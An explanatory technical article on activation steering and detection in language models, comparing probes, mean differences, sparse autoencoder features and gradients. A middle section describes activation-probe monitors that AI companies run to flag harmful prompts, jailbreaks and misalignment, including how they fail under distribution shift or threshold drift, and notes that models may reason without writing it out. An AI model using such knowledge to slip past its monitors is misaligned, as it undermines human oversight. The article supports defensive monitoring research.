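The comparison between the mean difference and the groups matters more for choosing a method. On Llama 2, the groups in the table scored higher than the mean difference on all three tasks, by up to 18 points. On Gemma 2, they scored higher on sentiment and detoxification, but the mean difference scored slightly higher than every group on knowledge conflicts, with or without neighbours. Both methods used contrast data, so the groups' advantage can't come from having labels. A group built this way resembles a mean difference with its smaller components removed, and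 those components may be mostly noise and confounds. Some of the advantage may also come from stronger steering. In the Llama 2 sentiment test, the fluency score was 4.37 with the mean difference and 3.95 with the group that included neighbours.

The labels of the selected features do little to explain why a group works. For detoxification on Gemma 2, the three features with the largest differences had labels about creative expression, differing values in relationships and medical test results. Only the fourth and fifth, for anger and vulgar language, were obviously related to the task. The neighbours of these two included features for profanity and frustration, while those of the medical feature were labelled as punctuation and names of notable people.

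## Why a direction that detects well may steer badly

On AXBENCH, the linear probe detected concepts about as well as any method but steered worst of all. Neuroscientists had already met a similar problem with classifiers that recognise mental states from brain recordings. Many assumed that a classifier's largest weights showed which brain regions were involved. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that this assumption can be badly wrong, and warned that a surgeon who relied on it might cut the wrong tissue. Much of their explanation also applies to language models.

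### Filters and patterns

Their simplest example has two sensors. The first picks up a brain signal s plus interference d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the interference:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The two weights are equally large, although the second sensor picks up none of the signal and is useful only for cancelling the heartbeat.

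The vector (1, −1) is a *filter*, which extracts a signal by cancelling noise. The vector (1, 0) is the signal's *pattern*, which lists how much the signal adds to each sensor. To fake the brain signal in a recording, one would add the pattern, because adding the filter would also insert an upside-down heartbeat.

In a language model, the entries of an activation take the place of the sensors. A behaviour of strength s adds s times its pattern a to the activation, and a filter w estimates s from the result:

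h = sa + everything else

estimate of s = w·h

Detecting a behaviour requires w, while steering requires a. A linear probe's weights are a filter, because training adjusts them only to separate the two classes. A sparse autoencoder's encoder vector is also a filter. In the toy example, the encoder vector (1, −0.75) had a negative second entry only to stop enthusiasm from registering as flattery.

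The mean difference is closer to a pattern. If the behaviour shifts every activation by the same vector and all other differences average out, the mean difference equals that vector. A decoder vector is also closer to a pattern, since it is what a feature adds to the rebuilt activation.

Haufe and colleagues proved that a filter's pattern is proportional to

Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of entries varies together. There is no need to compute the whole matrix, because the covariance of each entry with the filter's score gives the same vector. Anyone with a trained probe and a good sample of activations can therefore find the matching pattern. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic brain recordings, because a decoder may give weight to places with no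 relevant signal just to cancel correlated noise.

The filter and the pattern would point the same way if the entries of an activation were uncorrelated and varied equally, but real activations are far from this. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models that process text, audio and images represent five emotions. Assigning each activation to the emotion with the nearest average activation was right only 24% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Rescaling the activations to remove the correlations between entries raised the procedure's accuracy to more than 90%.

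### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, which average (0, 0) for plain replies and (2, 0) for flattering ones. Within each group, both entries are normally distributed with variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so they tend to rise and fall together for some reason unrelated to flattery, such as the reply's formality.

The mean difference is (2, 0), so scoring along it uses only h₁. The two group averages are 2 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92.

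A filter does better by using h₂ to predict the noise in h₁. The best prediction is 0.9h₂, so the filter subtracts it:

score = h₁ − 0.9h₂

The groups' average scores still differ by 2, because h₂ has the same average in both groups. But the standard deviation of the noise falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, so the averages are now 4.6 standard deviations apart and the AUROC is 0.999. Doubling the weights gives the filter (2, −1.8), which ranks replies in the same order. Multiplying this filter by the covariance matrix gives (0.38, 0), which points along the mean difference, in agreement with the conversion formula.

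Steering an average plain reply, at (0, 0), by adding the mean difference moves it to (2, 0), the position of the average flattering reply. Adding the filter instead, until h₁ has risen by 2, moves it to (2, −1.8). Among flattering replies with h₁ = 2, h₂ averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so −1.8 is 4.1 standard deviations from that average. The model has almost never processed such a combination, so it may have unpredictable effects in later layers.

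A researcher who checked the steering with the same probe would miss this problem. With the weights (2, −1.8), the average flattering reply scores 4, while the steered activation scores 2 × 2 + 1.8 × 1.8 = 7.24, so the steering would appear to have worked extremely well.

A weaker push along the filter does less damage. Stopping when the score reaches 4 leaves the activation at about (1.1, −1.0), well within the normal range for flattering replies, but h₁ has then moved only 55% of the way to its target. Pushing harder moves h₁ closer to the target but also adds too much of something other than the behaviour.

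The two vectors also differ when used to remove the behaviour. Removing the component along the mean difference leaves only h₂, which carries no information about flattery, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. Removing the component along the filter leaves the perpendicular direction, which still detects flattery with an AUROC of 0.75.

### The same gap in Llama 2

*Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, a 2023 project on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, tested directions in all three ways. The data were pairs of sentences, one describing a more pleasant situation than the other. The directions included a mean difference, a logistic probe and the difference between the activations for "Love" and "Hate".

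The probe was the most accurate at picking the more pleasant sentence, at about 83%. "Love" minus "Hate" reached about 78% without any training data, and even random directions reached around 60% in later layers. The probe's direction had a low cosine similarity with all the others.

To test steering, the researchers added each direction while the model continued 500 texts, and a separate classifier rated how positive the continuations were. In later layers, the probe did significantly worse than the other methods. To test removal, they subtracted each direction from the activations and trained a new classifier on what was left. Removing the probe's direction made no visible difference. Removing the mean difference worked about as well as LEACE, the erasure method that corrects for correlations.

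The researchers suggested that the probe had picked up spurious correlations, which help to classify this dataset but don't affect the model's output. That may be right, but a probe can behave this way without making any mistake. In the two-dimensional example, the probe's filter is the best possible detector for the data, yet it steers badly and removes little.

### Where the mapping is only approximate

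A mean difference reflects every average difference between the two sets of texts, including confounds such as length. Converting a probe's weights w into the pattern Σw does not remove these confounds if they were present in the probe's training data.

A decoder vector is a pattern only under the autoencoder's model of the activations. The conversion formula assumes that the scores are uncorrelated with the part of the activations they fail to explain. Autoencoder training doesn't guarantee this, because it gives up some reconstruction accuracy for sparsity. Absorption can also put a broad concept into a narrow feature's decoder vector.

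Two logistic probes trained on the same data may also steer quite differently, depending on how heavily each penalises large weights. With a very heavy penalty, the probe points almost along the mean difference, while with a light one it can cancel noise.

The analogy with brain recordings is also imperfect, because adding a pattern to a recording does not change the brain. In a language model, the activation is both a record of what the model has computed so far and the input to the next layer, so adding a pattern to it changes what the next layer receives. But the pattern describes what accompanies the behaviour at one layer, and later layers may not use it.

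Some theory favours averages for steering. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) shows that averaging contrastive activations gives the least-squares approximation to an ideal fixed vector for reproducing a prompt's effect. Both this result and Im and Li's theorem use squared distance, rather than the model's response, as the measure of success.

Finally, filters and patterns are both linear, but models also process activations in nonlinear ways. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. No fixed pattern can describe this vector, because its length determines which task it steers towards. The result shows that a model's response to a direction can change completely with strength, though ordinary steering vectors may not behave this way, since Hewitt trained this one to do so.

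### Gradients for writing, activations for reading

Neither a filter nor a pattern measures how the later layers will respond. A *gradient* does, at least for small changes. It lists how much the model's output would change if each entry of the activation rose slightly. For a small push αv, the change in the output is approximately

α(g·v)

where g is the gradient. If the later layers in the worked example responded only to h₂, g would be proportional to (0, 1). Adding a little of the mean difference would then have almost no effect, even though it correctly describes how flattering replies differ from plain ones.

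In September 2026, Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, compared directions built from the two kinds of information on 15 tasks and ten language models. The tasks cover grammar, facts about places, the language of a text, demographic categories and simple algorithms. For the gender task, one context can continue with either "he" or "she", and there are three ways to turn this contrast into a direction:

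- **Activation values:** put each word into the text, record the activations and subtract them. This is the ordinary mean difference.
- **Activation gradients:** stop just before the word, find how changes in the activation would affect the model's prediction error for "he" and for "she", and subtract the two gradients.
- **Parameter gradients:** do the same for changes in the model's weights. Steering then means editing the weights.

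Averaged activations detected the concept best, but gradients were better at changing the model's behaviour. Averaged parameter gradients did this best overall. Averaged activation gradients achieved most of the same improvement without changing the weights, so the advantage comes mainly from using gradients rather than editing weights.

Timing probably explains part of the gap between detection and steering. Activation values can't distinguish "he" from "she" until the word is in the text, but steering has to act before the model chooses the word. Ye and colleagues found a similar effect when they compared activations from just before an answer with activations from the answer itself. Drechsel and Herbold also saw it in sparse autoencoders. In most models, features chosen by their activity before the word were worse at detection and better at steering, though still far worse at steering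 than the gradient methods.

Drechsel and Herbold also tried learning separate encoder and decoder vectors for each concept. This approach was consistently worse at detection than simple averaging, and it didn't reliably improve steering. So having two vectors doesn't help unless training fits each one to its use.

Most of these tasks involve choosing between a few words, which suits gradients because the target is easy to specify. Flattery has no single target word, so a researcher would need to choose example replies and compute the gradient for their tokens. The study doesn't show how well that would work.

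### The best layer for each use

The best layer for detecting a behaviour can differ from the best layer for steering it, even when the method stays the same. Researchers sometimes steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, also from September 2026, tested this practice on three models that process text, audio and images.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion probes trained on audio or images worked best on text at layer 27, the last of its 28 layers (counting from 0), but steering was most effective at layer 20. Across the three models, the best steering layer was between 48% and 74% of the way through the model. The best probing layer ranged from 29% to 100%, and in one model it came before the best steering layer.

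To measure the effect of layer choice, Wang, Dang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy on 30 neutral prompts. At each layer they tested, they added a vector 12% as long as the activation. A separate classifier then estimated the probability that the reply expressed joy.

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.02 | −0.08 to +0.13 | +0.02 |
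| 18 | +0.15 | 0.00 to +0.31 | −0.07 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.55 | +0.39 to +0.69 | −0.10 |

At the layer where the probe worked best, steering with the joy direction had no more effect than steering with a random one. Steering at layer 27 had about 7 times the effect of steering at layer 18, though this ratio is uncertain because the interval for layer 18 just includes zero, and dividing by an effect close to zero gives an unstable result. The paper's headline figure of a 26-fold gap is a less fair comparison because it compares steering at four layers with steering at one.

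The gap probably exists because steering needs enough remaining layers to turn the added vector into a change in the text. At layer 27, only the final normalisation and the output matrix remain, so the vector can make certain words more likely but can't affect any further processing of the token. Very early layers are also poorly suited to steering, because the model hasn't yet formed a stable representation of the emotion. Wang, Dang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the activations at each layer and found that steering worked best after the representation had become stable but before the model had committed to a word.

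Three models and one family of concepts are not enough to establish a universal band. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues had their strongest results around layer 13 of 32, slightly earlier than this band. A search for the best steering layer can reasonably start in the middle of the model, and it should test other layers besides the one with the best probe.

### A weight edit with two vectors

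A widely discussed result from November 2026 relied on separate vectors for detecting and steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. The small model often repeats the same few lines of reasoning until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of the small model's weights, and the model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

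Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, showed that within each edited layer the change amounts to adding one vector in varying amounts:

x′ = x + (v·m)u

Here x is the residual stream activation, and m is the list of 3,584 hidden values in the layer's feed-forward part. The vector u sets the direction of the push, and v·m sets its strength for each token. The vector u has 1,024 entries, while v has 3,584.

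Astra found u by mean difference, using four pairs of short texts it wrote itself, each pairing productive reasoning with a looping version of it. To find v, it measured how strongly each hidden value pushes the residual stream towards looping, then reversed and amplified the strongest pushes. In a control test on training problems, editing along a random direction gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with about 9% for the original model and 55% for the best edit.

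Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, describe the edit as activation steering whose strength depends on the context, and call v a "sensing vector". Training v while keeping u fixed improved the edit further. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a much better u than the small model's real output.

Barry instead chose v to be a detector. He labelled tokens as looping or productive, then searched for a v with few nonzero entries that would give a large push on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. With Astra's u, this version scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit, which scored 50.9% in the same test.

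However, a sensing vector is useful but not essential for stopping the model from looping. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) used gradients to choose which weights to finetune. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, these small edits raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. The edits were concentrated on entries that hardly vary from token to token, so they mostly added the same vector at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those entries.

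### How later layers respond to small pushes

A preliminary experiment compared contrastive directions with sparse autoencoder features by measuring how strongly later layers respond to a push along each, without testing for any particular behaviour. It assumes that a model with many overlapping features must be insensitive to small amounts of interference between them. If so, a small push in an arbitrary direction should have little effect on later layers, while a push along a direction the model uses should have a large effect.

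The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B. At an early layer (layer 2 in Gemma and Llama, layer 7 in Qwen), they gradually turned the activation of a prompt's last token towards a chosen direction, keeping the activation's length constant. They recorded how far this moved the activation at the second-to-last layer.

Each contrastive direction was the difference between the mean activations of two classes, with 30 matched prompts per class. The pairs were English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. The autoencoder directions came from the features that were most active on the prompt. For random directions, the researchers used differences between the activations of unrelated web texts. This is a tougher baseline than random numbers because these differences tend to lie along directions in which activations naturally vary.

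Contrastive directions moved the later layers at much smaller angles than autoencoder features or random directions did. Autoencoder features mostly behaved like random directions, including features picked at random from the dictionary and features active on the opposite class, such as Mandarin features applied to an English prompt. The result also held when the researchers let the length vary, pushed at layer 8 of Gemma and measured the effect on the model's predictions.

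The later layers' strong response seems to matter for behaviour in at least one case. In Qwen3, turning English prompts about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80% of the output tokens Mandarin. The output began to change at roughly the angle where the later layers began to respond.

Decoder vectors are supposed to be closer to patterns than to filters, so that distinction doesn't explain their weak effect here. The effect may be weak because switching from English to Mandarin changes almost everything about a text, while a single feature may cover only a small part of that change. Testing in early layers may also have put the features at a disadvantage, since Arad and colleagues found hardly any output features there. Repeating the test in later layers, with features chosen for their effect on the output, would show whether the result applies to the features people would use for steering.

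### Testing reading and writing separately

Researchers should choose the vector and layer separately for detection and steering. For detection, they can compare probes, mean differences and encoder vectors at every layer, using labelled texts that they did not use to find the directions. For steering, they can compare mean differences, decoder vectors and, where the target is easy to specify, gradients. They should test each steering vector over its own range of strengths, with a random direction of the same length as a control.

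How well a direction steers has to be judged by the model's output, not by a probe's score on the steered activations. If only a trained probe is available, it is worth converting its weights to the corresponding activation pattern before steering. A researcher might end up using a probe at layer 27 to detect joy and a mean difference at layer 18 to produce it.

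## Detecting a behaviour in unfamiliar data

A monitor has to work on texts unlike the contrast data, because users write in other languages, raise other subjects and invent new jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training). A direction can rank held-out texts from its own dataset almost perfectly and still fail on unfamiliar texts like these.

Testing a detector on held-out texts shows whether it has learned quirks of particular training examples. If a confound runs through the whole dataset, like reply length in the earlier flattery example, the test will miss it because the held-out texts contain it too.

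### Why features might generalise better

Sparse autoencoder features seemed able to avoid this problem. Autoencoder training doesn't use the contrast data, so accidental differences between the two sets can't shape the features. A detector built from a few features also has few weights with which to fit such differences, whereas an ordinary probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, each with its own feature or small group of features.

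The weak point is that someone still has to choose the features, usually with a contrast search, which can rank a confound first.

In preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting misuse of biology, sparse autoencoder features slightly outperformed ordinary probes (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, October 2024).

### A test on 113 datasets

Four months later, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. For the feature detectors, they trained a logistic probe on the activities of the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. For the ordinary detectors, they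 trained a logistic probe and four other standard classifiers on the activation itself.

Trying many feature detectors and reporting the one with the best test score would have inflated the results. Kantamneni and colleagues instead imitated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. They then checked whether adding feature detectors to the options improved the AUROC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, this practitioner picked a feature detector for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without that option. Harder conditions, where features were supposed to help, gave these results:

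| Condition | What varied | Effect of using features |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Label noise | Up to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain |
| Distribution shift | 8 test sets unlike the training data | Often worse |

For label noise and distribution shift, validation data is a poor guide, so they compared one feature detector directly with a logistic probe.

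The shifted test sets included translations, altered names, and cartoon characters in place of historical figures. On one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. It did poorly in French because it was narrower than its label, "mentions of living rooms", not because it had picked up a confound.

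They also tested whether irrelevant features caused the drop in performance. For three of the shifted tasks, a language model ranked eight features by how relevant their descriptions were. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for logical entailment. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so most of the loss came from features that did not themselves generalise.

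The earlier positive result from Anthropic used each feature's highest activity anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, while the ordinary probes still used only the last token, the share of datasets on which features did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes also used every token, through a learned weighted average. Much of the features' apparent advantage had therefore come from using more of the text. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared in this way when the researchers looked for a stronger baseline.

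### Harmful intent and new jailbreaks

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a study on detecting prompts in which the user asks for something harmful, whether or not the model refuses. The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks. They also made some requests harmless by changing what the model had to do with the text, for example by asking only how many words it contained.

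The shifted test set contained 3,850 prompts from different sources than the 4,046 training examples. It included harmless prompts that look toxic, as well as jailbreaks and harmless rewordings absent from training. An ordinary linear probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted test set.

Single features could not fit the training data. Groups of about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar data but clearly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the dictionaries further on the chat model's conversations closed only about half the gap.

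Some of the missing information was in the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. A probe trained on reconstructed activations had an AUROC only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar test data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and that the autoencoder's dictionary may represent spurious patterns just as well as genuine ones.

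After this study, the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing results alone would not have justified the change. They also cited negative results on steering and on removing dangerous knowledge, and the shortage of convincing successes elsewhere. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how, by December 2025, the team had moved more generally from reverse-engineering models to working directly on safety problems.

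### Was the test fair to features?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect dictionary might have lost the comparison, because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the autoencoder had found the right ones. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person choose which features the detector may use by reading their descriptions. One of the post's authors replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the dictionary is missing the right concept or the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept.

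In the same thread as Marks, another reader suggested that a feature might track the model's own concept of harm, which could differ slightly from the one used to label the dataset. Such a feature would match the labels less well than the probe but might better predict whether the model will refuse. That is a good reason not to dismiss features as a way of studying models. But a monitor has to flag what its operators consider harmful, and the probe does that better.

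### Mean differences when correlations change

Neither study tested a mean difference. On AXBENCH, mean differences and probes detected concepts about equally well, but the test texts came from the same process as the training texts.

The two-entry example from the previous section shows how a shift in the data could favour the mean difference. The filter h₁ − 0.9h₂ had an AUROC of 0.999 because it used h₂ to cancel noise in h₁, while the mean difference used h₁ alone and had an AUROC of 0.92. The cancellation works only while the two entries stay correlated. If their correlation drops from 0.9 to zero on new data, subtracting 0.9h₂ adds noise, and the filter's AUROC falls to 0.85 while the mean difference's stays at 0.92.

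The filter remains the better detector as long as the correlation is above 0.45, so a moderate shift wouldn't reverse the ranking. In the harmful-intent study, whatever correlations the probe relied on evidently still held in the new jailbreaks. It is therefore worth measuring which of the two generalises better for each behaviour, using data from a second source.

### Detectors with few or no labelled examples

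All the trained detectors need labelled examples, which may not exist yet for a new kind of misuse. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors that need no labelled examples. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and their contributions to the model's output. The neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but generally better than keyword search or similarity search.

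A handful of positive examples may be enough to switch to a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested imbalance only down to 5% positives, but *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) covers cases with even fewer. With only 1 to 10 positive examples, training on many negative examples worked better on average than training on equal numbers of each. Ordinary text without the behaviour is easy to collect, so there is little reason to discard it to balance the classes. Larger models also needed fewer positive examples.

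### When one text in a thousand is positive

AI companies already use activation probes as monitors. A probe reuses activations that the model has computed anyway, so it needs far less compute than having a second language model read every text, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains. Companies usually use a cascade, in which the probe checks every text and a model that needs more compute reviews the texts the probe flags. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run such cascades. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

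Another, newer reason to monitor activations is that models' written reasoning may reveal less as they do more of their thinking without putting it into words, as Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Most monitored behaviour is rare, which makes false alarms the main difficulty. Suppose 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90% of harmful texts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million texts:

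- 1,000 are harmful, and the probe flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are harmless, and the probe flags 9,990 of them.

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms, about 8%, are correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct.

Having only 8% of alarms correct is tolerable in a cascade, where a second model reviews the texts the probe flags. Suppose the reviewing model confirms 95% of the correct alarms and only 2% of the false ones. That leaves 855 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so 81% are correct. The reviewer reads only 1.1% of the texts. The texts the probe wrongly flags may also be harder than average for the reviewer, so the real gain is likely to be smaller.

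Even a detector with an excellent AUROC can raise many false alarms when harmful texts are rare. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 that catches 90% of harmful texts also wrongly flags about 0.1% of harmless ones. When 1 text in 1,000 is harmful, slightly more than half of its alarms are false.

A small difference in AUROC can also mean a large difference in the number of cases missed. *ObserverBench* (2026) compares two probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when 1% of items are attacks and an auditor can inspect only 2% of all items. An ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.983 and missed 2.05 attacks on average, while a probe on 127 autoencoder features had an AUROC of 0.953 and missed 4.67. Normally distributed scores would produce a similar gap, with about 23% of attacks missed at the higher AUROC and 43% at the lower. The researchers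 ran this comparison on one model and one layer after seeing their main results, and they caution against generalising from it.

Unfamiliar data can also make the threshold unsuitable without affecting the ranking. Suppose that scores are again normally distributed, and that the probe with 90% detection and 1% false alarms scores every text from a new group of users half a standard deviation higher. The AUROC stays the same, but the false-alarm rate rises to 3.4%, and only about 3% of alarms are correct. The operator therefore needs to measure false alarms on a large sample of recent, real traffic. A probe that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless texts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate and 90% detection, only 23% of alarms would be correct.

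### Finding out what a detector has learned

Sparse autoencoder features remain useful for finding mistakes in a detector's training data, even where they are less accurate than probes. A probe's weights don't show what it responds to, but a feature can be interpreted by reading the texts that activate it most.

Smith and colleagues found a serious flaw this way in an early version of the harmful-intent data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to be active on question marks. They checked the prompts and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They also found differences in formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them before the final tests. Because they had used features to help clean the data that the near-perfect probe was trained on, the comparison of AUROCs understates what the features contributed.

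Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The detectors used only the last token, which was more often a full stop in ChatGPT's texts and more often a space in the human texts.

An ordinary probe can expose the same flaw with a little more work. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it also scored punctuation highest. Features have an advantage because sites such as Neuronpedia have already collected the examples, and because a dictionary lists several possible confounds separately instead of mixing them into one score.

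Reading the examples is better than trusting a feature's label. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a labelling method that gives a language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't. The contrast should help rule out descriptions that fit both groups.

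Features can also help find wrong labels in a dataset. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature was active on many plainly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with the dataset's labels on 25%. An ordinary probe also picked out many of the errors, but on the mislabelled sentences the single feature agreed with the corrected labels considerably more often, probably because one feature has little capacity to fit wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have made more mistakes on the correctly labelled ones.

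Smith and colleagues point out that these flaws are in the data, so a researcher can look for them with the dictionary of a small open model, such as Gemma 2, before training a probe to monitor a larger model that has no dictionary.

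## Using the two methods together

Sparse autoencoder features can help clean a mean difference as well as a dataset. A researcher can use them to split the mean-difference vector into separate changes, then keep some and drop others before steering.

### How a mean difference splits into features

An activation h equals the part that the autoencoder rebuilds plus an error ε:

h = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

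Averaging this over the flattering replies and over the plain ones, then subtracting, cancels the constant:

v = Δf₁d₁ + Δf₂d₂ + … + Δε

Here Δf₁ is the first feature's average activity on the flattering replies minus its average on the plain ones, and Δε is the same difference for the error. The equation is exact for any dictionary, because the error term includes whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

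Suppose three features differ between the two sets: flattery by +2.8, length by +1.5 and punctuation by +0.4. Suppose also that their decoder vectors are orthogonal with norm 1, and that the autoencoder has no reconstruction error. The mean difference then has norm √(2.8² + 1.5² + 0.4²) ≈ 3.20, so its cosine with the flattery vector is 2.8/3.20, or 0.875. Removing the length feature's term raises the cosine to 0.99.

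Keeping every term gives back the ordinary mean difference, so any gain depends on which terms the researcher changes. Adding up only the largest terms produces a feature group like those Liu and colleagues tested, which beat the mean difference in five of the six comparisons described earlier. This sum leaves out the error term Δε, while subtracting the unwanted terms from v keeps it. Either choice can make the direction worse, because the error may contain part of the behaviour, part of a confound, or both.

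When decoder vectors overlap, subtracting a feature's term from the mean difference is also different from removing that feature's direction. Suppose the mean difference is 2.8 times the earlier flattery vector, (1, 0), plus 1.5 times the enthusiasm vector, (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.7, 1.2). Subtracting the enthusiasm term leaves (2.8, 0), which is pure flattery. Removing everything along the enthusiasm vector leaves about (1.79, −1.34), whose cosine with flattery is only 0.8. This vector equals 2.8 of flattery minus 1.68 of enthusiasm, so steering with it would make the model flatter people unenthusiastically. It also points the same way as the flattery feature's encoder vector, a direction that is good for detection but poor for steering.

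### Encode first, subtract afterwards

The Δf values come from a contrast search, which encodes every activation before subtracting the averages. Encoding the mean difference directly is quicker but gives misleading values.

Mayne and colleagues showed the problem in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, using a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) computed from 340 pairs of prompts. They gave the encoder this vector and then a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active features were the same both times. The strongest had an activity of 95 for the corrigibility vector and 89 for the zeros.

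The encoder's bias causes this. The offset that all real activations share points strongly against some encoder vectors, and training gives those features a large positive bias to cancel it. A mean difference lacks the offset, so the bias alone switches the features on. Scaling the mean difference to the length of a real activation doesn't restore the offset.

The encoder also can't represent a decrease in a feature's activation, because its lowest possible output is zero. For example, if a hedging feature averages 3 on plain replies and 1 on flattering ones, its Δf is −2. In the corrigibility data, 51.2% of the features active on either kind of prompt were more active on the negative prompts, so this shortcut misses about half of the changes.

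Some of the hidden decreases then show up as false increases. One feature was strongly active only on the negative prompts, and its direction was nearly opposite to a second feature's (cosine −0.82). The second feature was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but it still appeared in the encoder's decomposition of the corrigibility vector, because subtracting the first feature's direction is similar to adding the second's.

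Encoding before taking the difference avoids both problems, since every input is a real activation and a difference between two activities can be negative. Mayne and colleagues proposed this order but left testing it to later work. They warned that encoding both sides of each pair can introduce the autoencoder's errors twice.

### Amplifying the most distinctive features

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, change the activities before taking the mean difference. They score each feature by how clearly it separates the two sets:

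score = |Δf| / (variance on positive texts + variance on negative texts)

They multiply the activities of the k highest-scoring features by a factor m, leave the others unchanged, decode, and add the original error back. Because decoding only multiplies and adds, the new mean difference is

v′ = v + (m − 1) × (the selected terms of v)

In the example with three features, selecting flattery and setting m to 10 gives terms of 28, 1.5 and 0.4, and the cosine with flattery rises from 0.875 to 0.998. If the rule also selects the length feature, the terms become 28, 15 and 0.4, and the cosine is 0.88. The rule can reduce noise spread over many features, but it also amplifies a consistent confound, because the confound separates the two sets just as the behaviour does.

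Zhao and colleagues tested six concepts, including sycophancy and left-leaning political speech, with 50 prompts each. On Llama 3.1 8B, the plain mean difference raised the share of replies showing the concept by 19 percentage points on average, and the denoised version raised it by 26. On Gemma 2 2B, the increases were 9 and 10 points.

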